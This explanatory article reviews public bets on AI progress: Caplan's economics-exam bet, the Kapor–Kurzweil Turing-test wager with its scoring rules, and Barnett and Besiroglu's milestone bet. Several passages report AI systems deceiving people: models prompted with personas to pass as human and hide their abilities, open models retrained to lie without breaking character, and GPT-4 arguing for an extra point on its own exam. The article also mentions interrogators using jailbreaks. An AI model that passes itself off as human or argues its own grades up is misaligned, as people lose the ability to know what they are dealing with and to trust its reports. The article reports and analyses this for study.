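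As of early December 2026, Caplan does not appear to have conceded publicly, paid Barnett or run the six exams. Forecasters have long expected him to lose a bet soon. A 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) shows a median date of January 2025. In February 2025, a market listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chance of beating Barnett at 7%. The deadline is more than two years away, and Barnett has a reason to wait, because the AI he can choose keeps improving.

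### The same model on other professors' exams

Two days after Caplan published GPT-4's second A, the economist Landsburg (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that it had scored 4 out of 90 on nine 10-point questions from recent final exams in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. He had already reported in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) that the older ChatGPT scored zero.

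Steven Landsburg's questions are short puzzles in which a familiar phrase leads to the wrong answer. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price, and the question is which fruit someone who likes both equally should buy to do what is best for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear because competitive markets are efficient. The right answer is the apple. A monopolist limits production to keep the price above the cost of growing one more apple, whereas in a competitive industry the price equals the cost of growing one more pear. Since the prices are the same, the apple costs less to produce and buying it uses fewer resources.

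Caplan's exam had little of this. Two of its questions asked what an economist (Landsburg, in one case) had argued in print, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. Without those questions, GPT-4 would have had 53 points out of 80, or 66%, still above the 60% needed for an A. But it did badly on the question most like Landsburg's own, about what happens to mechanics' wages when a government starts to license them. Caplan gave it 3 points out of 10 and Barnett gave it 2. GPT-4 could miss questions like this and still get an A from Caplan, because there were few of them and his boundary for an A was low.

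Landsburg's exam also shows why a bet needs a clause about flawed exams. One question asked how many families would leave a town if its grocery stores merged into a monopoly, and his answer was four. Readers found a mistake in the monopoly price, which Landsburg corrected from $4 to $7.50. With the right price, each family loses about $45 a month instead of $20. No family in the question would pay more than $25 in rent, so all twenty would leave. A better model might have correctly answered twenty and been marked wrong. GPT-4 would have failed under either answer, since it wrote that a monopolist sets its price equal to its cost and then gave no answer.

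The computer scientist Scott Aaronson got a result in between. In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* (Aaronson, 2023), he reported that GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100 on an exam that, as far as he knew, had never been on the public internet. His teaching assistant then suggested showing GPT-4 the marks for one problem and asking whether it disputed them. GPT-4 asked for an extra point, arguing that its method was right even though its answer was wrong.

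All three professors tested GPT-4 within about two weeks. If Barnett had made the same bet with Aaronson or Landsburg, he would have been behind that April, when Caplan was already expecting to lose. A result on one professor's exams is therefore weaker evidence about "university exams" in general than one might assume from the terms of the bet.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of any of these exams with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence that AI would now pass Caplan's test is indirect, though strong.

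Leaked answers no longer plausibly explain high scores in general. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools for searching the literature and writing code, got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Caplan's exam is different because he marks explanations rather than checkable answers. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson as saying that AI could now help with proofs in his own specialty but almost certainly could not yet write a whole paper.

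Exam results from Brown University come closer to Caplan's exam. In 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano let his students take a midterm at home. Lubnina reports in *Троечники, как всегда, самые интересные персонажи*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that 86 students averaged 96%, compared with 65–80% in earlier years. Many answers contained unusual arguments that matched ChatGPT's. Serrano held the final in a classroom, and the average fell to 48.6%. Nobody knows which students used a chatbot, and the two exams were different, so these figures do not give a score for any model. They suggest that a chatbot can now get top marks on an economics midterm at a leading university.

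Barnett would very probably win if Caplan set the six exams today. The main risk to him now is that Caplan's suggested answers sometimes depend on Caplan's opinions, rather than that the AI cannot do the economics. Barnett could reduce that risk by choosing a model trained on a great deal of Caplan's writing.

### Whether passing exams matters

Several readers thought the bet was about the wrong thing. One joked under Caplan's announcement that studies show little overlap between what AI does in school and the skills it needs on the job. The joke was aimed at Caplan, who wrote a book arguing that education mostly certifies ability and teaches few useful skills. Another said that passing exams has no economic value, and that he would rather bet on AI writing marketing copy or television scripts.

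Good evidence supports this objection. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test of realistic tasks from many occupations that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. If a test made of job tasks can overstate how useful a model is, a midterm probably overstates it more. In June 2026, UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026) reported that the best model passed only 24% of the time on a harder benchmark of professional work, which covered more than 50 industries and counted only perfect scores as passes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

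The reply is that Caplan chose the test. When ChatGPT got a D, he expected people to ask who cares about a midterm, and answered, "I care." He took the D as evidence that AI was not yet as good at economics as most of his students, and that enthusiasts were showing off only its best work. After that he could hardly dismiss a good mark, and to his credit he didn't try.

The exam is a fairly direct test of Tabarrok's claim about students but a poor test of whether AI will transform the economy. Caplan treated these as separate questions. He told The Guardian that GPT-4 had improved much faster than he expected and that its economic effects would be larger and come sooner. But he had expected so little that the effects could be ten times what he had thought "and still not be huge". He gave the example of telephones, which he said took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe.

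Caplan has since bet on the economy directly, on terms printed in his *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. This avoids the objection about exams, but one of the bettors is again the judge. Karnofsky wins if such a year is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan", who must go by actual output even if the official figures differ.

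## Designing a test for the bet: Kapor against Kurzweil

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil wanted to bet on whether a machine would match human intelligence in general, but they had no ready-made test. Caplan had used existing exams, and Levy and Tromp could rely on the rules of chess and Go. Kapor and Kurzweil started from the Turing test and then, by Kurzweil's account, spent months negotiating the rules.

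### Turing's game

In a 1950 paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. He considered the question too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with one based on a party game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a computer took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator questions a person and a computer, each of which tries to seem human. The computer passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person.

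Turing did not settle whether the interrogators should be experts, how much they should know about the people they question, or how often they must be wrong for the machine to pass. He predicted that by 2000 machines would fool an average interrogator about 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He never made 30% a pass mark, as Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, though some people have since treated it as one.

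William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that "the" Turing test is really a family of similar tests. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with a machine and notices nothing wrong, and aggressive probing, in which an expert tries to expose it. A machine can easily pass the first kind and fail the second, so two people who bet against each other on "the Turing test" without specifying which kind they mean could both be right.

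### Why each man expected to win

Kapor and Kurzweil's *By 2029 no computer* (2002) sets out the bet and each man's reasons. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation allows only even odds, so Kurzweil's stake shows only that he thought he would probably win, although he has sounded much surer in public.

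Kapor stressed that a judge can ask about a wide range of subjects, including art, science, personal history, relationships and the links between them. He doubted that a machine without a body, senses or emotions could talk convincingly about them. He thought most knowledge of this kind is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through experience and never write it down, so a machine could not get it from books. He expected that a smart judge would expose even a computer that had absorbed a whole library and might earn a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

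He also pointed to the field's record. In the 1980s, enthusiasts had expected programs called expert systems to match human specialists in many professions. Investors lost the money they had put into the idea when the programs turned out to work only in narrow areas.

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. This gave 20 million billion operations per second, which he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach before 2020. For the software, he relied on neuroscience. Researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected scanners the size of blood cells within 20 to 25 years. He predicted that engineers would copy the brain's methods into a machine, which would then educate itself by reading.

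In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the argument about experience Kapor's most compelling objection. He answered that machines would also learn from dealing with people. He agreed that emotion was the hardest thing for a machine to handle, but saw no reason engineers could not reproduce the parts of the brain responsible for it.

Neither man's account fits what has happened since, so if Kurzweil wins, his date will have been more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Large language models now come closest to passing the test, and engineers built them without first understanding how the brain works. The models learned mostly from text, a method Kapor thought could not succeed and Kurzweil treated as the last stage of a much longer project.

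### The rules

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, a committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it, and these two members choose a third who can represent a middle position. The Long Now Foundation fills any seat the men leave empty, so the bet can outlive both of them. If it has to replace Kurzweil or Kapor, it must try to find someone who shares the views in that man's 2002 essay.

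The committee appoints three judges and three foils, who are people interviewed alongside the computer for comparison. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. A trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, eight per judge, and a session consists of at least three trials. The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and any of them may make up a life story.

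The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. At least two of the three judges must label the computer human.
2. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. (The median is the middle of the three ranks when they are in order.)

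The first condition does not depend on how the foils do. A suspicious judge who labelled all four candidates as machines would count against the computer, even though the judge also failed to recognize three people. This helps Kapor, because Kurzweil needs to win on both conditions.

Kapor and Kurzweil also had to define "human" and "computer". In the bet, a human is a biological person as people understood the term in 2001. The person's intelligence must not have been enhanced by machines, implanted or external, or by genetic engineering beyond 2001 levels. A computer may use any technology except biological people or biological neurons, though it may simulate neurons.

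In 2002 the definition of a human must have seemed relevant only to science fiction. It now has a practical use, because a judge could ask a chatbot for questions, or a foil could ask one for replies. Taken literally, though, the definition might exclude anyone who regularly thinks with the help of AI, which by 2029 could be almost everyone the committee would want to appoint. A sensible committee would probably apply it only to AI use during the interviews.

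Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session and supply the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it or raise the money. The foundation may refuse to hold more than two early sessions if it thinks more would be too much work. Each trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the foils', so a session of three trials takes 126 hours, plus the time the committee spends organizing it. Cost is unlikely to stop Kurzweil from calling a session.

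The two men can change the rules if they both agree, and if either is unavailable the committee can do so. In both cases there are only four permissible grounds:

- the rules are inconsistent with each other;
- the rules conflict with Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence;
- the rules are unfair;
- the rules are impossible to carry out in practice.

These grounds are broad, but as long as both men are available, either can block a change that would hurt him. The rules also clarify that Kurzweil has until the end of 2029, since "by 2029" in the bet's headline could mean before that year begins.

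### How hard the test is to pass

The ranking condition is easiest to understand from an example. Suppose that the judges rank the four candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 is lower than Foil A's but higher than those of Foils B and C. It has matched or beaten two foils, so it meets the condition.

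Now suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 2 and 1, the first foil 1, 3 and 3, the second 3, 1 and 4, and the third 4, 4 and 2. Two judges have each ranked a person as less human than the computer, and may well have labelled the computer human. But the computer fails because its median rank is 2, while the foils' medians are 3, 3 and 4. The second condition stops a machine from winning merely because each judge was more suspicious of somebody else.

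Kapor and Kurzweil did not write down how the results of the three trials combine, and this could decide the bet. Suppose that each judge independently labels the computer human with probability *q*. The chance that exactly two judges do so is 3*q*²(1 − *q*), and the chance that all three do is *q*³. Adding these gives the probability that the computer meets the first condition in one trial:

3*q*² − 2*q*³

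At *q* = 0.75 this is 84%. The value 0.75 is a natural one to try because a judge who knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, but cannot tell which, will label the computer human three times in four.

The 84% figure leaves out the ranking condition. If the judges' rankings are also random, the computer meets that condition in 9/16 of trials, or 56%. Its median rank would be among the top two half the time without ties, and ties count in its favour. If each judge labels the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, a computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the first condition, so its chance of passing the whole trial is 56%.

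| | One trial | All three trials | At least two of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First condition only, *q* = 0.75 | 84% | 60% | 93% | Over 99% |
| Both conditions, judges who cannot tell the candidates apart | 56% | 18% | 59% | 92% |

A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would thus have an 18% chance if it had to pass all three trials, and a 92% chance if it had to pass only one. A person who secretly took the computer's place would have the same chances. Kurzweil could improve his chances by calling both early sessions, which would make three sessions in all and raise the 18% to about 44%.

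These figures assume that all judges and trials are independent, but they would not quite be. All three judges in a trial talk to the same foils, and a weakness one judge finds in the computer will probably be there for the next. The rules also leave open whether each trial has new judges. Still, the gap between 18% and 92% is so large that the committee needs to settle the question before a session begins, because afterwards Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives would each know which answer made their side the winner. The committee does not appear to have published a clarification.

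### Eugene Goostman

On 8 June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. People around the world wrote to Kurzweil to congratulate him on winning his bet.

Kurzweil turned down the victory. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he objected that a naive judge is easy to fool in five minutes, and that posing as a child with imperfect English in effect restricted the conversation. He had also talked to the chatbot himself. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it said it had forgotten the exact number. It also asked where he lived, and kept asking after he had told it.

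According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the Long Now Foundation asked Kapor on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and he replied, "Not at all."

Others thought Goostman had failed even by Turing's own standard. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) points out that the judges correctly identified the program almost 70% of the time, but they should do no better than chance if a machine passes. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* sets a much stricter standard, requiring the machine to be indistinguishable from a real pen pal for a lifetime. No bet could use that standard, because the bet could never be settled.

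By the formula above, a program like Goostman that convinced each judge with probability one third would meet the first condition in 26% of trials. It would do so in all three trials only about 2% of the time, but in at least one of them 59% of the time. The ranking condition and the two-hour interviews would presumably stop such a weak program anyway, but the 59% figure is still a good reason for the committee not to let a single successful trial decide the bet.

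In his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted a period of such premature claims, which informed critics, probably including himself, would debunk. He also predicted that a machine would be able to pass long before most people agreed that one had. If he is right about that delay, a formal session matters a great deal to him, because he can't count on public opinion to catch up by the end of 2029.

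### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The next well-known claim had much better evidence behind it. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that people had picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Their fuller version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), appeared in the journal PNAS with a third, longer study.

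In the first two studies, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. One study used 126 undergraduates at the university, and the other used 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, and the typical conversation had just eight messages.

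The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. As a check on the interrogators, they also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

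| Machine | Prompt | Chosen as human by undergraduates | Chosen as human by Prolific users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a model can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. ELIZA's result supports this, since some interrogators chose it as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

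Jones and Bergen's 73% cannot be used as *q* for the bet, because guessing produces different scores in the two tests. Their interrogators chose between two witnesses, so one who guessed would pick the computer as the human 50% of the time. In the bet, each judge labels four candidates. If every judge named exactly one machine, a judge who guessed would label the computer human 75% of the time, and a computer that scored 73% would be doing slightly worse than the average human candidate.

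The interrogators' methods are probably more useful than the headline number for predicting who will win the bet. Kapor had expected a judge to expose a machine by asking about human experience, but questions about experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training data contain so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People have evidently written down more of what Kapor called tacit knowledge than he thought, or at least enough for a model to get through a short chat.

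Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them, but few did either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Most of the conversations were close to the friendly kind that Rapaport describes. A judge in the bet would have two hours and good reason to ask probing questions.

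Jones and Bergen's third study addressed the short time limit by requiring 205 people from Prolific to talk for the full 15 minutes. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time.

The model changed along with the length of the conversation, so the drop from 73% to 59% does not show that longer conversations make machines easier to detect. Both tests included LLaMa with the same persona, and its figure among Prolific users fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but not nearly enough to do better than guessing.

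The bet requires two hours with each candidate, far longer than a 15-minute test. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert interrogators, as future work. Experts might not be much better, since in all three studies people who knew more about language models or used chatbots often were no more accurate than anyone else. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific users, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. But none of the participants had practised, and the researchers did not tell them after each round whether they had been right. Judges for a $20,000 bet could prepare for weeks, with access to the same kinds of models.

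The experiments make a win for Kurzweil much more plausible than it was in 2014, when he had to reject a chatbot that could not answer a question about adding marbles. But they don't come close to showing that a current model would pass the test he agreed to.

### Whether the computer has to play dumb

A computer can reveal that it isn't human by showing more knowledge or skill than any person has. Under the rules of the bet, it is supposed to respond in as human a way as possible, so it has to hide such abilities. For example, it should not multiply two eight-digit numbers unaided or explain tax law in six languages.

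In the experiments, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness did not know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen explains that the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. The model could act like a person but, as Bergen put it, might be less able to work out what that would take.

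Some followers of the bet think this is unfair to Kurzweil. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader recalls a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the machine was not "dumb enough". The trader disagrees, since Kapor's 2002 essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human being exactly. Kurzweil's own writing supports the trader's view. He noted in 2002 that a machine has to invent and defend a life story, which is harder than remembering a real one. It would therefore have to exceed human intelligence to pass, and he wrote that this was what he was betting on.

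The trader seems to be right, because both men knew that the test required more than intelligence. Kurzweil might still argue for a change on the second of the four grounds, saying that the rules no longer serve Turing's intention if judges identify the machine only by its superior knowledge. But he would need Kapor's agreement, and the change might be unnecessary, since a prompt of a few paragraphs made GPT-4.5 hide most of its knowledge.

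The persona could cause a different argument. The rules allow fictional life stories, so Kurzweil could enter a shy 19-year-old who writes in slang. But Kurzweil complained that Goostman's pose as a foreign child restricted the conversation, and Kapor could make the same complaint about this character, though it would lower a judge's expectations much less. The character would also have to stay convincing for six hours in each trial, against foils who may be adults with plenty to say about their lives.

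### Whether developers would allow an entry

Language models often admit to being AI unless told not to. The same Manifold trader expects that nobody will ever train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, and concludes that Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. Developers can also forbid customers, in their terms of use, from passing a model off as a person.

This is probably a smaller obstacle than the trader thinks. Jones and Bergen did not retrain their two models, which still fooled most interrogators. Meta released LLaMa for download, so an entrant could train a copy to stay in character without asking a company to run it. Rules against impersonation exist mainly to protect people who don't know that they may be talking to a machine, but everyone in the bet's test would have agreed to take part. A developer might well give permission, if only for the publicity.

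Honesty training could still make a small difference. Under the rules, three judges question the model for two hours each in every trial, so Kurzweil needs one that will stay in character through 18 hours of questioning in a three-trial session. A model that breaks character once with a judge may lose that judge's vote. If the companies with the strongest models refuse to take part, Kurzweil may have to enter a somewhat weaker one.

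### Where the bet stands

As of late 2026, neither man has won. The Long Bets page showed no result in spring 2026, and there is no public sign that anyone has appointed the committee or held a session.

Kurzweil has not changed his forecast. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and thought the date might be conservative. A September article, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, also reports that he stands by his prediction of about 2029. Kapor has said much less. His "Not at all" from 2014 appears to be his latest public comment on whether a particular machine has settled the bet, and it is too old to reflect his view of language models.

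Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil, but their confidence varies by platform. In late October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question put the probability at 85%. Traders on Manifold, who use play money, were less confident. The price in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was 60% in July 2025, and in November two similar markets listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* were at 52% and 55%.

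Part of the gap may come from the wording. Barnett asks whether an AI will complete the test in the bet. The 60% market resolves to "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, and a later note says that no other Turing test will count. A machine could therefore be good enough in 2028, and convince most experts in some other experiment, without the market resolving to "yes". For example, a trader might think there is an 85% chance that a machine will be good enough and, if one is, a 70% chance that someone will enter it and the committee will declare a pass in time. That trader should pay no more than 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%.

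A concession could make the forecasts diverge in the other direction. If Kapor conceded without a test and the foundation announced Kurzweil as the winner, the Manifold market's main condition would be met even though no AI had completed a test. One trader on *AGI When?* thought this was the most likely way for Kurzweil to win, and expected chaos on the prediction markets if it happened.

Forecasters on Metaculus (2022) are also predicting when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, in which the judges and the human foils all try to expose the machine. This test does not depend on Kapor, Kurzweil or the foundation. In October 2025 the median estimate was 10 May 2029, less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline. The forecasters' range ran from November 2026 to October 2033, so many of them thought it quite possible that a machine would pass such a test only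 after Kurzweil had lost the bet.

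## Betting on a list of tasks: Barnett and Besiroglu, Marcus and Brundage

Kapor and Kurzweil bet on a single test, so an unclear rule about how three trials combine could decide their bet. Other bettors have written a list of tasks and agreed how many of them AI has to complete. A list suits a disagreement about general ability, which no single task measures, and one badly worded item matters less. But a small change in the number of tasks required can turn a likely win into a likely loss.

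### How the required number changes the bet

Suppose that a list has ten tasks, that AI has the same chance *q* of managing each one by the deadline, and that the results are independent. The chance that it manages at least eight is

45*q*⁸(1 − *q*)² + 10*q*⁹(1 − *q*) + *q*¹⁰

The terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes. The table gives the result for other required numbers too.

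| Successes required | Each task 50% likely | Each task 80% likely | Each task 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 | 38% | 97% | Over 99% |
| At least 7 | 17% | 88% | 99% |
| At least 8 | 5% | 68% | 93% |
| At least 9 | 1% | 38% | 74% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

With tasks that are each 80% likely, someone who needs eight successes will probably win, and someone who needs nine will probably lose.

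Success on real tasks is correlated, because the same general models drive progress on most of them. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each task has a 90% chance of success if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each task then has a 50% chance overall, as in the first column, but the chance of at least eight successes is about 46% instead of 5%. Correlation can also hurt the side that needs many successes, if those successes were already likely. If each task has a 95% chance in the fast case and a 65% chance in the slow one, the average is 80%, but the chance of at least eight successes is about 63%, compared with 68% if the tasks were independent.

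The tasks also differ in difficulty. If seven tasks each have a 95% chance of success and three have a 10% chance, the average is just under 70%. Ten tasks that each had that average chance would produce at least eight successes 37% of the time. The unequal list does so only 20% of the time, because at least one of the three hard tasks has to succeed. A quick way to judge such a bet is to sort the tasks from easiest to hardest and count up to the required number. The outcome depends almost entirely on the eighth-easiest task when a win takes eight successes out of ten, and mostly on the second-easiest when it takes two out of seven.

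### Two events out of seven

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound an alarm. Its author put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who bet on AI's side against Caplan nine months later, thought this claim was greatly overstated. He and Tamay Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen.

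Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and a reader called Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500. They asked for 3 to 1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030, since AI would have four more years to meet the bet's conditions. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted and risked $1,500 to win $500. He therefore needed a 75% chance of winning to break even, and they needed a 25% chance.

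If the seven events were independent and each had a 23% chance of happening, there would be about a 50% chance that at least two would happen. If each had a 34% chance, that would rise to about 75%. Someone could therefore think each event unlikely and still have good reason to bet against Barnett and Besiroglu.

The table lists the seven events, Barnett's retrospective view of each, and the status of each at the first deadline.

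| Event | Barnett's later view | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Guessing already earns 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years | Average passed 80% in 2023; less clear for every subject |
| A laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power for training was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose him this item | Unclear, since laboratories seldom publish the cost |
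| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer per problem | Faulty programs could pass the test's checks | Probably met |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
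| A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads a dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at close to human speed | Still expected to be right | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already good, and most drivers cover that distance | Not met |

MATH and the Olympiad are enough to lose both bets, because the 2030 version also allowed only one event. A low threshold helps because nobody needs to resolve the doubtful cases once two clear ones have happened.

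Even MATH could have led to a dispute, because the terms excluded results from models trained on the test questions. Researchers later reported that models did worse when the numbers in the problems were changed, and a reader cited this as evidence that the answers had leaked. Another reader replied that changing the numbers often makes a problem harder for people too, and that the leading models had shown little memorization when tested on a newly written set of easier problems. The second reader's argument seems better. The 2025 Olympiad doesn't raise this problem because its questions were new.

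Robots had still done neither of the physical tasks, and they have not come close since. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid robot is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

The wording also made these two items harder to meet. For the dishes, Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a public video or report that gave failure rates and timings, so an untested robot would not count. For driving, they wanted figures from Tesla itself. A reader asked them to accept any self-driving service, since the advance might come from Waymo or another company. But the terms did not require a robot with hands. Another reader imagined a huge machine of vibrating trays, spinning rubber cones and an electromagnet for the cutlery, which might put dishes away safely without being intelligent.

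Forecasts that readers made in 2022 suggest that Barnett and Besiroglu were not unusually bad at forecasting AI progress. One reader who worked with robots expected AI to miss both the MATH and the Olympiad targets even by 2030, but correctly doubted that AI would meet either the dishes or the Tesla target by 2026. Another reader expected all seven events to happen by 2024.

### Conceding before the deadline

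Barnett began to doubt his side of the bet within three months. In June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. He downloaded the problems and found many that simple software could solve. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions and on the harder examples that bloggers tended to pick. He also learned that the old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even by the standards of 2022, so the low score was little evidence of what larger models could do.

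He now put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are exactly the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate the expected value of each bet had fallen to zero. He had thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but made it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

By November he expected to lose both. In a comment under *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress and had not thought carefully about the individual events. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was on course to lose unless progress slowed a great deal. The first mistake was about the future, but anyone could have found the second in April 2022 by reading the test questions.

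OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported an average of 86.4% on MMLU. Readers started to claim victory. Barnett pointed out that the condition required over 80% on every subject, which an average did not establish. Another reader thought a British government plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would satisfy the $1 billion condition. Barnett answered that the money had to go into training a single model. He was right about the wording both times, but he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early", and he conceded on 16 March.

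Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he thought he very probably would. He expected that if he won, it would be on a technicality, which did not interest him. He did not ask Besiroglu to concede too, and Besiroglu did not do so until 23 December 2023. Both men paid Helm-Burger, who accepted the money for his AI safety research but kept the option of returning it if the events failed to happen.

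The concession was a good forecast. If only MATH and the Olympiad count, Barnett paid more than two years before he lost. Manifold's market on the bet stayed open after he paid because it depended on the seven events. In February 2025, traders there still gave him and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning, although both had conceded.

After the loss, one reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim about dangerous AI arriving within three to seven years, since he had offered the bet as a challenge to it. Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay that transformation long after AI had mastered the exams.

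Barnett had already said when he offered the bet that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a large effect on the economy. But that also means the bet was a poor test of the post he was answering. A LessWrong moderator objected at the time that someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still decline the 2030 bet, because taking it made sense only for people who thought two of the milestones were more than 70% likely. Barnett replied that the seven events were much easier than dangerous AI, so anyone who took the danger seriously should expect several of them. The post's author partly disagreed, having in mind a future where AI was extremely good at writing software but robots and self-driving cars were still poor. In that future, only the MMLU and APPS milestones looked likely.

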